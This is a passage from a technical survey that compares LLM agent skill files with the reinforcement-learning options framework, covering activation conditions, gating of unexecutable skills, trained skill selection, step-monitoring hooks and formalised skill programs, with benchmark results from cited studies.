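Mi and colleagues' termination prompt requires the model to answer "done" if the termination condition is met or if the activation condition no longer holds. Their definition of β does not mention the second rule, though it resembles Sutton and colleagues' assumption that an option can start wherever it might continue. The second rule can end a text skill too early. The mailbox skill in the first section applies when the room text mentions a *closed* container. Once the agent has opened the mailbox, that condition is false, and the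 rule would end the skill with the leaflet still inside. To prevent this, the skill's author would have to write an activation condition that also covers the half-finished state, as in the mailbox option.

### What is left of the theorem

The theorem about semi-Markov decision processes assumes a fixed set of options on an MDP, each with a well-defined π and β and each running until it terminates. Most of these assumptions are harder to justify for a library of text skills.

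Relying on a language model's judgement is the least serious of the problems. A frozen model with a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings gives every possible answer some probability, so its chances of typing "open mailbox" and of answering "done" are both well defined. Nobody can write down the functions that give these probabilities, but the theorem only requires them to exist. If the model samples its answers, β is a probability, even though Mi and colleagues define it as 0 or 1.

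These functions depend on both the text and the model. Mi and colleagues took skills learned by an agent based on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and gave them to agents based on three other models. The texts stayed the same, but the options changed because each model has its own probabilities of acting and stopping. An option value Q(s, o) estimated with one model is therefore at best a first guess for another.

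A more practical worry is that one model may interpret all three texts. If it misreads the game's output as showing an empty mailbox, it may stop taking objects and also mark the skill as finished. An option's program for stopping would still check whether the mailbox was empty. The theorem still holds because it does not require independent errors, but the termination condition catches fewer of the mistakes made during execution.

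The state is a bigger problem, because the model sees only a growing transcript of observations and actions. *SIRI* points out that such a transcript is generally not a "sufficient statistic" of the hidden state, meaning that it doesn't tell the agent everything about the state that matters for what happens next. For example, two games can have identical transcripts even though a closed mailbox holds a leaflet in one and is empty in the other.

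Treating the whole transcript as the state fixes this. For a fixed way of setting up games, the transcript and the next command determine the probability of every possible reply, which is all the Markov assumption requires. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) takes this approach with skills written as code. Each skill has a set of histories from which it can start, and its policy and termination condition also depend on the history. A skill can stop when something unexpected happens, such as the agent losing health, and a language model then chooses the next skill.

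The same repair solves a second problem. A semi-Markov option can depend only on what has happened since it started, whereas a language model can read the entire transcript. While searching a chest, it may use a clue from a room it left 50 commands ago. If the skill's starting state includes the full transcript, that clue is part of the starting state, and the theorem still applies when the model uses it.

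When the whole transcript is the state, every step makes it longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier state within an attempt and rarely meets the same state in another. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every option in every state, which it can't do if it sees most states only once. It therefore has to treat similar transcripts as the same, and the theorem doesn't cover how well this works. Trimming the transcript also discards earlier information that the state needs. For example, if the software keeps only the latest Mastermind guess and its pegs, two games with the same latest turn look identical even though different codes remain possible in each.

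The changing library violates an assumption outright. Mi and colleagues collect a batch of attempts with one version of the library before they revise it, so the theorem can apply within a batch but not from one batch to the next. Suppose the three-step option from the Q-learning example, with its target of 0.729, is a skill. If a revision deletes the next skill, which was worth 1, and the best remaining one is worth 0.5, the first skill's value falls to about 0.36, even though its text is unchanged. After a revision, every stored value may be out of date, including the values of skills that were not revised.

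### Language labels on learned options

Some systems limit their use of natural language, which preserves more of the options framework. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to name options. One of the paper's test environments is Office World, a small grid where an agent fetches coffee and mail and delivers them to an office while avoiding obstacles such as plants. Four true-or-false variables track whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail.

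Each option has preconditions and effects expressed in such facts, and a program uses them to work out where the option can start and when it ends. The agent learns the policy in between by Q-learning. Suppose an option changes the facts from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0), meaning that the agent had coffee and has now delivered it. A language model labels the option act(coffee, office) based on this change. If the policy succeeds often enough, the agent stores it under that label. When the agent encounters a new option, the model labels it too, and the agent reuses the stored policy if the labels match.

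Yao and colleagues found that when their agent moved from one delivery task to another, it learned faster than an earlier system without the labels. In the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbing from the right ladder to the middle one got the same label whether or not the character was carrying a key, so the agent could use one policy in both cases. This works because the key does not affect climbing. But because the label omits the key, it would also match in a game where the key did matter, such as one in which carrying a heavy object made jumps shorter.

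Like the descriptions in *Voyager*'s library, the language here helps the agent find a behaviour but does not tell it how to carry one out, since the label act(coffee, office) contains no route. The theorem's assumption of fixed options also fails here because the agent is still learning its option policies and keeps adding new options, a problem that predates language models.

### A language model with a menu of options

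Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, use a small language model to choose between options for agents playing cooperative games on a grid. At each decision, the model sees a short menu, such as "eat apple" at one position and "clean dirt" at another, and answers with a letter. Code determines which entries appear, a planner computes the route and makes the moves, and the option ends on completion, failure or a timeout. All three parts of the option are therefore exact, and only the choice between options depends on the model's judgement.

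A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted the options from each game's source code. An algorithm then learned when to hide them. It played a cooking game, Overcooked, at random for 4,000 episodes and recorded which options did what their names described. It added a rule for hiding an option only if the rule accounted for at least five failures and would have hidden no successes. One such rule hides "start cooking" when the pot is empty, which accounted for 31,887 failures. The algorithm thus learns an initiation set from experience, without a human or model judging whether a situation fits a description.

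Mao and Perrault list four departures from the strict options framework:

- The options are fixed and symbolic, so the agents discover no new ones and do not learn when to end them.
- Each option runs until it ends, with no interruptions, and β is always 0 or 1.
- The code that builds the menu may use information that the agent itself cannot see.
- Each training run draws its own version of the option library.

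The framework already allows the first two restrictions, and the theorem requires a fixed set of uninterrupted options. The fourth matters little within a run, because the library stays the same. The third is a real departure. An option can become unavailable for reasons that are not in the agent's observation, so the agent may face different choices in situations that look identical to it. Mao and Perrault explain elsewhere in the paper that when there are several agents, their options end at different times, so the team as a whole is not a single semi-Markov decision process.

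The models needed the menu badly. In Cleanup, a game in which agents must clear dirt from a river before apples will grow, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters chose the cleaning beam in 95.8% of 5,250 decisions and never once turned to face the dirt. Mao and Perrault compared several versions of the same model, training some of them with reinforcement learning:

| What the model chose from | Trained? | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
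|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primitive actions | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu of options | No | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Options written out freely | Yes | 59.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Menu of options | Yes | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

The menu alone was nearly enough in Commons Harvest, where agents share patches of apples, and almost useless in the other two games. Training on primitive actions failed in all three games because the model hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. In the fourth row, the model had a similar set of long actions but no menu of the possible ones, and it had to write its choice as structured text. It never delivered a soup. This suggests that exact starting conditions are valuable even when a model makes the choice. However, the menu also spares the model from writing valid text, and each trained version comes from a single training run.

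## Activation conditions: when a skill may start

In Mao and Perrault's games, code hid options that could not work, so the model was never offered "start cooking" when the pot was empty. Most skill libraries don't filter options this way. Each skill comes with a sentence or two of English about when to use it, and that description has to cover several questions.

### Relevance, executability and benefit

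An activation condition often mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether the skill concerns the situation (relevance), whether the agent could complete it now (executability), and whether using it would produce a better result than using no skill (benefit).

*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant at Wix, a website-building company. Three users send it the same message, "I want to connect a domain", and a skill called connect_domain fits all three requests. But the skill would start and then abort for each of them, because one already has a domain connected, one has a free plan that lacks the feature, and one does not own the site.

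Other skills run without trouble and still do harm. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wanted to buy 100 Apple shares at $150 each. Without a skill, the agent placed the order. With a skill for placing stock orders, it looked up the market price, tried to buy at $227.16, and did not have enough money. The result was worse even though the skill correctly told the agent to keep any price the user had set.

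In a household text game, an agent had to put a tomato on a microwave and called a skill for heating objects. The skill ran because the agent was holding the tomato, although the task did not ask for a hot tomato. The agent took 18 steps to finish a task that takes about 6.

| Skill and situation | Relevant? | Executable? | Beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a domain, for a user with a free plan | Yes | No | No |
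| Heat an object, when the task is only to put a tomato on the microwave | No | Yes | No |
| Place a stock order, when the user has set a price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heat an object, when the task needs a hot egg and the agent is holding an egg | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the agent with the skill finished the task, while the agent without it wandered between countertops and cabinets until it ran out of steps.

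In the options framework, the initiation set covers whether an option can run, and the option value Q(s, o) covers whether running it is beneficial. The framework needs no separate test of relevance, because an option that does nothing for the current reward has a low value. A text activation condition usually has to cover both executability and benefit. Initiation sets in reinforcement learning can also reflect benefit. Jong and colleagues, for example, excluded the goal's room from their options' initiation sets because the options would have slowed learning there, even though they could have run.

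### Scores and thresholds

A binary condition, such as "the inventory contains a key", is either true or false. A graded condition gives a number, such as the similarity between a user's message and a skill's description, and the skill starts if the number exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold prevents some *false starts*, where a skill starts when it should not, but causes more *missed starts*, where a skill does not start when it should.

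If the score is the probability p that the skill will help, the best threshold depends on how much a helpful start gains and how much an unhelpful one loses. Suppose a helpful start saves six minutes and an unhelpful one wastes two. Starting saves time on average when 6p > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.25. If an unhelpful start takes an hour to repair, as it might for a skill that publishes a website, p has to exceed about 0.91. A similarity score is not such a probability, so its threshold has to come from testing.

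Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, built a graded condition for benefit, which they define as the expected result with the skill minus the expected result without it. They had a model answer the same question twice, once with the skill's text in the prompt and once without. The comparison scored 1 if only the answer with the skill was correct, 0 if only the answer without it was correct, and ½ for a tie. For a new question, their rule takes up to five of the most similar past questions for that skill and computes:

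score = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the result of past comparison j, and wⱼ is the similarity between its question and the new one. The skill loads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose there is only one past comparison, with a similarity of 0.6, and the skill helped. The score is 1.1/1.6, or about 0.69, so the skill loads. If there is a second comparison, with a similarity of 0.8, and the skill did harm, the score falls to 1.1/2.4, or about 0.46, and the skill does not load. If all past comparisons are ties, the score is exactly 0.5 and the skill does not load.

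Guo and colleagues tested this on 160 new questions in logic and medical calculation, with 20 skills and 12 past comparisons for each. Without these records, the rule never loads a skill, and the model answered 81.9% of the questions correctly. With them, it answered 91.3% correctly and loaded a skill for 26.3% of the questions. A language model that decided without records did equally well but loaded a skill for 98.8% of the questions. Compared with that approach, using the rule with records shortened the prompts but did not produce more correct answers. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cites a similar result for the same method. Accuracy was 83.8% both with the rule and with a word-matching search that always loaded its top result, but the rule loaded a skill for only 31.5% of questions.

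The past comparisons also show why an agent should not judge a skill by its successes alone. The model was right with the skill in 227 of 240 comparisons, but in 204 of those it was also right without it. It was right only with the skill in 23 comparisons and only without it in 7.

### Who or what starts a skill

Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, a software system for agent memory, list six ways to activate a procedure: a manual start, a default for a certain role, a trigger word, a classifier, a goal becoming active, and a supervisor's order. Four kinds of trigger cover most of what agents use in practice:

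- A user types a command. In Claude Code, "/deploy" starts a skill named deploy.
- Software finds a keyword or pattern. *ReSkill* (2026) compares the agent's previous action with a stored pattern, so a skill about interpreting search results can load right after a search and at no other time.
- A classifier, often a separate model, decides that the message or task belongs to the skill's category.
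- The agent's own model reads the descriptions of all available skills and opens one.

A command is the safest trigger for an action with serious consequences, but the user has to remember that the skill exists. A pattern always gives the same result for the same request but misses requests that are worded unexpectedly. Classifiers and language models handle paraphrases better, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

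Many systems combine triggers. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes designs in which the model proposes a skill and the surrounding software decides whether to permit it. In Claude Code, both the user and the model can start a skill by default. The `disable-model-invocation` setting reserves a skill for the user. Claude Code Docs recommends it for deployment, so that the model does not publish an application because the code looks ready. If the model tries to start a reserved skill, the software blocks the call and returns an instruction not to reproduce the steps some other way. The `paths` setting limits automatic loading to when the model is working on files whose names match a pattern.

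### How often agents miss a skill or start the wrong one

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) measured how often agents fail to start a skill they need, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks that each required one. The agent saw each skill's name and a short description, and had to open the skill's file itself. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 65%.

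*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports an even larger gap between models. In Codex, GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 smart contract audits, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them in none. The paper concludes that the agent program matters little, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed near zero in other agent programs too. Han and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, since the same model's rate doubled when they changed the agent program.

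The more skills a job needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to start. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that if four skills each start independently with probability 0.6, all four start only about 13% of the time. They have designed 20,400 trials with two newer models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to test which descriptions, instructions and task wordings change how often skills start.

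A larger library also leads to missed starts. When Han and colleagues increased the number of installed skills from one to ten, models started the right one less often, and increasing it to 30 changed little. In most failures, the agent opened no skill, and it opened a wrong one in only a few percent of runs. In a separate test, the researchers put the full text of the skill in the prompt from the start. This helped most for skills with abstract names such as "tdd" (test-driven development), which suggests many models had not recognised what those skills were for.

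To measure false starts, Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that overlapped with a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. False starts typically occurred when a task asked for a document on the skill's subject. The models that were best at using skills also tended to make the most false starts, but the six models behaved differently on only 9 of the 53 tasks, so this ranking rests on little evidence. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) also found false starts when a search gave models a shortlist of skills. The models often loaded one even if none was relevant.

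### Turning a vague condition into a checkable one

Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* improves the description "Process CSV files" by listing what the skill does, such as computing statistics, adding columns, drawing charts and cleaning data. The new description also covers requests that don't mention CSV, as long as the user wants to "explore, transform, or visualize" a table in CSV, TSV or Excel format.

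This should reduce missed starts, but "transform" could cover almost anything one does to a table. A more checkable version would be:

> Use when the task includes a .csv, .tsv or .xlsx file and the user asks for a statistic, a new column, a chart or cleaned data. Do not use for editing existing formulas or loading rows into a database.

The table applies all three versions to requests adapted from the same guide. The entries are predictions from the wording, not test results.

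| Request | Should it start? | "Process CSV files" | The guide's version | The checkable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a chart from "this data file", an .xlsx | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Update the formulas in an Excel budget | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Write a script that copies CSV rows into a database | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

A program can check the file extension, for example through Claude Code's paths setting. A model must still judge what the user is asking for, but readers will agree more often on what "a chart" means than on what "transform" means. If the selector compares texts by similarity, an exclusion can cause the skill to be selected for requests it should rule out, because the exclusion and those requests share words. *SkillAxe* (2026) therefore measures how close a skill's exclusion phrases are to the phrases that should activate it.

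Agent Skills recommends testing a description on about 20 realistic requests, including near misses like the last two in the table, and running each one about three times. A request that should start the skill passes if it does so in more than half of the runs. Three runs give a noisy result, since a request that starts the skill 60% of the time has about a 65% chance of passing, and one that starts it 40% of the time has about a 35% chance. Lee and colleagues require 60 starts in 60 runs before they accept a task and skill for their main experiments, because a skill with a true start rate of 95% would start in all 60 runs less than 5% of the time.

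An agent can be right not to start a relevant, executable skill if the skill offers no benefit. For example, Agent Skills notes that an agent may ignore a perfectly matching PDF skill when the user only wants it to read a PDF, which it can do with its basic tools.

### Removing skills that cannot finish

Ashkenazi and colleagues made executability an exact test. Each of Wix's ten skills for domains already contained checks that abort it, for example when the user does not own the site. Their system applies the same checks before the language model sees the skill:

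1. A semantic matcher decides whether the user's message is about domains, without looking at the account. If it is, all ten skills become candidates.
2. A program called the gate reads the current account and site data and tests each candidate's exit conditions. If any of them holds, it removes that skill.
3. The language model sees the remaining descriptions and decides whether to start a skill, answer from the knowledge base or ask the user to clarify.

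The gate shows the model the set V(m) = {s ∈ C(m) : not Eₛ(x)}, where C(m) is the set of candidates for message m, and Eₛ(x) is true if at least one exit condition of skill s holds in the current state x. The gate derives a skill's initiation set from part of its termination condition. A skill can start in any state where no exit condition would require abandoning it, much as an option can usually start in any state where it might continue.

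Between 9 June and 10 July 2026, the assistant received 756,641 messages, and the matcher assigned 23.1% of them to the domain skills. For those messages, the gate removed 59.4% of the candidate skills, or about six of the ten per message. The removal rate ranged from 28% to 94% across skills. Compared with showing all ten descriptions for every message, the matcher alone cut the description text by 76.9%, and the matcher and gate together cut it by 90.5%.

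To test whether the gate prevented mistakes as well as shortening prompts, the researchers replayed 1,000 conversations in which a relevant skill had failed a check, this time with all ten skills visible. The model chose a blocked skill in 78 of them (7.8%). The rate across all messages would be lower, because every replayed conversation had a blocked skill on the right topic. The researchers did not run the chosen skills or measure whether customers got better help.

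The gate is guaranteed to remove only skills that would have aborted, provided it applies the same conditions as the skill to the same up-to-date data. A skill that passes may still fail for some other reason, or the user may not want it. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer changes a skill's exit condition without updating the gate's copy, if the gate reads old data just after a customer has upgraded, or if a data field changes its meaning. Ashkenazi and colleagues recommend running the gate's and the skill's conditions on the same sample accounts before each release. They also warn that hiding a skill does not replace a permission check when the action runs.

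The gate outputs only a list of the remaining skills. Unless the software also passes on why it removed a skill, the model has to find out some other way why a customer on a free plan cannot connect a domain. The method also works only if a program can check the conditions in advance. In the mailbox game, players cannot know whether the mailbox is empty until they open it, so a gate with the same information could not test that condition.

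A gate could have helped another agent that Chen and colleagues recorded. The agent called a skill for examining an object under a lamp before it had picked up the lamp. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the call until it ran out of steps.

### Training an agent to skip a relevant skill

No such gate would have stopped the bad stock order, because the skill was able to run. Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs, each pair on the same task with and without access to skills. Skills improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, made it worse in 8.4%, and had no clear effect in 78.2%. Random variation between runs probably explains some of the changes in both directions. The descriptions of the skills the agent called were almost equally similar to the task in the helpful and harmful cases (0.721 and 0.719 on average), so a similarity threshold could hardly have separated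 them.

Their method, SelSkill, trains the model's weights to make this decision, whereas Guo and colleagues' rule leaves the model frozen. The training data consists of two kinds of pairs:

- Whole attempts: the model tries each task ten times, and the software pairs successful attempts with failed ones.
- Single decisions: the software returns to points where the model was especially uncertain about its next words. From the same history, it continues once with the skill and once without. A success beats a failure, and the shorter of two successes wins. If both fail, the software discards the pair.

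*Direct preference optimisation*, a standard training method, then makes the model more likely to produce the better member of each pair. For single decisions, training counts only the model's next three turns, which keeps it focused on the choice itself.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household text games, and on BFCL, which tests function calls over several turns. They then tested the BFCL-trained model, without further training, on factual questions (PopQA) and on customer service for an airline and a shop (Tau-bench). The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for PopQA and the success rate for the other benchmarks.

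| Benchmark and model size | No skills | Skills, without SelSkill | Skills, with SelSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4 billion parameters | 66.4 | 69.5 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, 8 billion | 78.9 | 75.8 | 86.7 |
| BFCL, 14 billion | 14.1 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| PopQA, 14 billion | 20.1 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| Tau-bench, 14 billion | 31.9 | 39.6 | 41.4 |

Access to skills alone made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse on ALFWorld. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 128 games, so the drop would be four games and SelSkill's lead over no skills would be ten. These differences are small, but SelSkill came out ahead on every benchmark.

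SelSkill cut the 8-billion-parameter model's skill calls from 2.55 to 0.44 per game but raised them from 0.73 to 1.01 per task on BFCL, so it did not simply teach the model to avoid skills. The share of calls that ran without an error rose from 71% to 100% in the games and from 44% to 74% on BFCL. On PopQA, the model looked up well-known subjects 57% of the time instead of 78%, and answered slightly more of those questions correctly. It still looked up obscure subjects 87% of the time.

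Simpler remedies worked less well. On ALFWorld, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 71.9% when the prompt discouraged unnecessary calls, and to 70.3% when the model had an explicit "skip" option. A separate classifier, trained to choose between calling and skipping, reached 79.7%. Training only on pairs of whole attempts gave 75.0%, while one round of training on pairs of whole attempts and pairs of single decisions gave 82.8%, so the single-decision pairs seem to matter.

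The models without skills did not receive this preference training, so part of SelSkill's lead over them may come from getting better at the tasks in general. On BFCL, the success rate in attempts that called no skill rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, which fits this explanation. However, the trained model may also have skipped skills on easier tasks. In another test, Chen and colleagues added 50 irrelevant skills from fields such as music streaming and fitness tracking. The model never called any of them, but its success rate fell from 24.2% to 21.4%, probably because the skill list was longer. Such skills are much easier to rule out than the near misses that Agent Skills recommends for testing.

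## Execution procedures: how text steers the agent's actions

Once a skill has started, it influences the agent only through the prompt. A language model reads the steps in a SKILL.md file together with everything else in its context window, then writes the next action. The steps are not executed like lines of code, so the model can depart from them at any point.

### One step with an active skill

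Mi and colleagues published the prompt that their agents use while a skill is active. One step works like this:

1. The software builds a prompt from the current state, the full text of the active skill and, in some games, a list of the commands that the game will accept.
2. The model writes "Yes" or "No" for whether the skill fits the current state, with a short reason.
3. The model works through the skill's steps in order and connects each one to something in the current state or in earlier feedback.
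4. The model writes exactly one action, and the software passes it to the game.
5. The game returns a new state. A separate prompt asks whether the skill has finished. If it has not, the cycle repeats with the same skill text.

If the model writes "No" in the second step, the prompt still includes a request for an action but no instruction to ignore the skill.

The prompt doesn't show which step the agent has reached. This matters little for a skill like StrategicPlanning, whose steps are mostly thinking that the model can complete before it takes any action. In the mailbox skill, each step is an action, so the model has to infer from the game's text that it has already opened the mailbox and should now take the leaflet. A Markov option doesn't track its progress either, but its policy covers every state the option can reach, whereas a list of steps usually covers only the expected path.

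An agent that uses SKILL.md files typically reads the instructions once. The instructions then stay in the transcript, and each later action and result adds text between them and the model's next decision.

### A closed fridge

Mi and colleagues show how a skill changes a single action in ALFWorld, a set of household text games. The agent has to clean a tomato and put it on a countertop. It goes to the fridge and finds it closed. Without a skill, the agent then tries the invalid action "take tomato 1 from fridge 1". With the SelfConsistencyCheck skill, it chooses "open fridge 1".

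The skill applies when an action must satisfy known rules or earlier feedback. Its procedure tells the model to propose an action, check it against those rules, revise and recheck it until it breaks none of them, and output the result. The model does all of this in its reasoning, so the game receives only the corrected action. The skill's text does not mention fridges, so the model has to notice that the closed door is relevant and know that opening the fridge comes first.

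Because the model writes its reasoning before the action, the probability of an action is a sum over everything it might write first:

π_LLM(a | s, ω) = Σ p(z | s, ω) × p(a | s, ω, z)

Here z is one possible piece of reasoning. Suppose the model chooses "open fridge 1" with probability 0.95 if the closed door appears in its reasoning, and 0.1 if it does not. If the door appears 90% of the time with the skill, the agent opens the fridge with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. If it appears 30% of the time without the skill, the probability is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355. The skill makes the right action more likely but does not guarantee it.

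Mi and colleagues present the fridge example as an illustration of the mechanism, not as evidence of a gain. It is a single comparison, and there is a simpler remedy. Their ALFWorld prompt tells the model to choose from the commands the game currently accepts, so software could reject any other command without a skill.

### Skipped, reordered and altered steps

An option's policy fixes the probability of each action, but the author of a text skill has no such control. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSENTRY*, describe two failures with a skill for separating short-term cycles from long-term trends in economic data:

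- *A skipped step.* The task combined data that came at different frequencies, such as quarterly and annual figures. The skill required the agent to convert them to one frequency before doing anything else. Claude Code had done this correctly before, but in some later runs of the same task it left the conversion out.
- *An altered step.* The skill specified a smoothing parameter of 1,600 for quarterly data. After the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning, Codex used 100, the value for annual data.

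The bad stock order in the previous section was also an altered step.

How often this happens depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. *SIGIL* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary SKILL.md files followed the procedure 26.2% to 54.0% of the time, depending on the model. In *Skill Following* (2026), agents could search a library of skills while solving problems such as short programming exercises, and human annotators judged that they had followed a skill appropriately in 9.3% of the sampled cases. This figure may be low partly because models can solve many such exercises without a skill. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks recorded tool calls against formal rules, found that most violations concerned the order of the calls.

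An agent can reach the correct answer without following the required procedure. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested agents on a benchmark modelled on "know your customer" checks, which banks use to verify who their clients are. Between 31% and 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the required verification tools. An ordinary accuracy score counts those answers as successes, but a bank that must show that it made the checks could not accept them.

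Some errors come from limited ability rather than from ignoring the text. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures with every step written out. Accuracy ranged from 1.5% to 49.0% among a dozen open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026) observed in *RunAgent* that models told to do something "for all" items in a set usually do it for only some.

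Departing from the text can also be the right choice, because a skill may leave out steps or include wrong ones. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) notes that agents adapt procedures and supply missing operations. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that a loaded skill can affect an agent's work, from the files it explores to the tests it runs, and can mislead the agent when the skill's assumptions do not match the task.

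### SkillSentry: checking each action as the agent works

Lu and colleagues built SkillSentry for agents that can carry out a skill but do so inconsistently. It uses *hooks*, points in the agent's loop where other software can inspect an action before it runs.

GPT-5.4 first converts the skill's prose into a structured list of steps. For each step, it records which others must come first and any required tool or parameter. It then uses successful and failed attempts to annotate each step with patterns for recognising the commands that carry it out, suggestions and warnings, and patterns of commands that led to failure.

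While the agent works, SkillSentry tracks which steps it has completed and compares each planned action with the list:

| The planned action | What SkillSentry does |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a step whose earlier steps are complete | Lets it run |
| Belongs to a step that should come later | Blocks it and names the missing step |
| Resembles one that led to failure before | Blocks it once with a reason, and lets it run if the agent tries again |
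| Matches nothing on the list | Lets it run, but does not count it as progress |

The agent receives a step's suggestions and warnings when it first reaches that step. Another check applies when the agent tries to finish. If SkillSentry crashes, the agent's action still goes ahead.

In one run on the economics task, the agent loaded the data and immediately tried to adjust them for inflation. SkillSentry blocked the action and reported that the frequency conversion was missing. The agent then combined the quarterly figures into an annual value and continued.

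SkillSentry recognises a completed step by the command's form, not its result, so a correctly formed command can count as progress even if it produces the wrong numbers. Treating a familiar mistake as a warning instead of a ban is sensible, because a command that failed in one task may be correct in another.

Lu and colleagues tested SkillSentry on Claude Code and Codex, with two models each. They used 15 skills that every agent-model combination had already completed at least once in five attempts, so the results concern consistency rather than new abilities. For each skill, SkillSentry learned from 50 requests and was then tested five times on each of 30 others. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and variation between repeated runs fell by 41.1%, while the agents used 8.7% more tokens. The 30 test requests for each skill were only three tasks, each worded ten ways, so the results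 cover a narrow range of tasks.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from. These are averages over the four combinations of agent and model:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent with the skill alone | 62.6% |
| SkillSentry without suggestions and warnings | 65.3% |
| SkillSentry without the patterns of past failures | 68.4% |
| All the guidance as text in the system prompt | 73.5% |
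| Full SkillSentry | 77.7% |

Without suggestions and warnings, SkillSentry still blocked steps in the wrong order and commands that had failed before, but it improved on the plain agent by only 2.7 percentage points. Giving the agent all the guidance at the start produced 10.9 points of the full system's 15.1-point improvement. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better advice, which SkillSentry learned from 50 practice requests that the plain agent did not have. Delivering the advice at the right moment added the remaining 4.2 points, which is consistent with the idea that instructions influence an agent less as more text follows them.

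### Replacing part of the prose with something more formal

SkillSentry leaves the skill as prose and adds a monitor, while other systems make part of the skill itself formal. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) turns individual skills into code that can change the agent's next action. MetaSkill, from *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (Shu, He and colleagues, 2026), keeps each skill in prose but makes the links between skills executable. The Agent Instruction Protocol, from *AIP* (Blumenfeld and Webber, 2026), rewrites a skill as a graph of steps.

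| System | What becomes formal | What stays in language | Flexibility it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill programs | When to correct an action, and how | The agent's ordinary decisions | A correction needs a trigger that code can detect |
| MetaSkill | The order of skills and the text passed between them | Everything inside each skill | The agent cannot rearrange the plan or loop back |
| Agent Instruction Protocol | The steps, their inputs and outputs, and many of the calculations | Steps that require judgement | A prepared script handles only the cases its author foresaw |

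#### Skill programs

A skill program has two functions. `should_activate()` takes the current state and the model's proposed action and returns true or false. `intervene()` can replace the action, add a message to the model's context, or do nothing. For example, one program replaces search queries of more than 15 words with shorter ones. Another sends the agent back to search when it tries to answer too early.

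This makes the correction exact, but the model still proposes every action and the code changes only those that meet its conditions, so the program is not a complete policy like an option's. The conditions can be crude. For example, a good 16-word query triggers the same rewrite as a rambling one.

Liu and colleagues tested the programs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024:

| Accuracy | Agent without skills | Skills as text in the prompt | Skill programs |
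|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require web searches | 31.2% | 20.5% | 51.0% |
| Mathematics | 34.2% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| Programming | 54.5% | 61.2% | 63.4% |

The programs had a large advantage only in web search, where an agent that is about to answer too early can still look for more evidence. Most of the interventions that changed an action made the agent keep searching instead of answering. In programming, the skills only add hints, because Liu and colleagues considered it too risky to let them rewrite code automatically. A stronger model might follow the text skills better, which would reduce the programs' advantage.

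Some of the programs, including ten of the 26 web-search skills, only pasted a fixed reminder into the prompt. Putting a reminder in code does not make the model more likely to follow it. Adding such skills to the others had effects ranging from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 3.5 across six test sets.

#### MetaSkill

MetaSkill is for jobs that require several skills, such as researching a subject, making charts and then building a presentation. For each skill, a plan lists which skills must finish first and which text it receives from earlier skills. Once those skills finish, software inserts the text and starts the skill in a fresh context window. Files stay in a shared folder. MetaSkill doesn't change how each skill does its own part of the job.

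Shu and colleagues propose three questions for deciding whether to formalise an instruction:

- Must it hold across several skills?
- Does it refer to something specific, such as the output of a named step?
- Can software tell whether the agent followed it, without judging the quality of the work?

"Start the slides after the research is finished" passes all three, but "Use a persuasive narrative" does not, because software cannot check whether a narrative is persuasive.

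The researchers tested MetaSkill on 20 jobs with two models. A judge model compared the finished products without knowing which method had made them. A score of 0.5 means the judge had no overall preference. MetaSkill scored 0.57 and 0.56 against the same plan written as prose, and 0.55 and 0.66 against a version in which the agent could read the formal plan but had to carry it out itself. Only the 0.66 score was clearly above 0.5 after accounting for variation between tasks.

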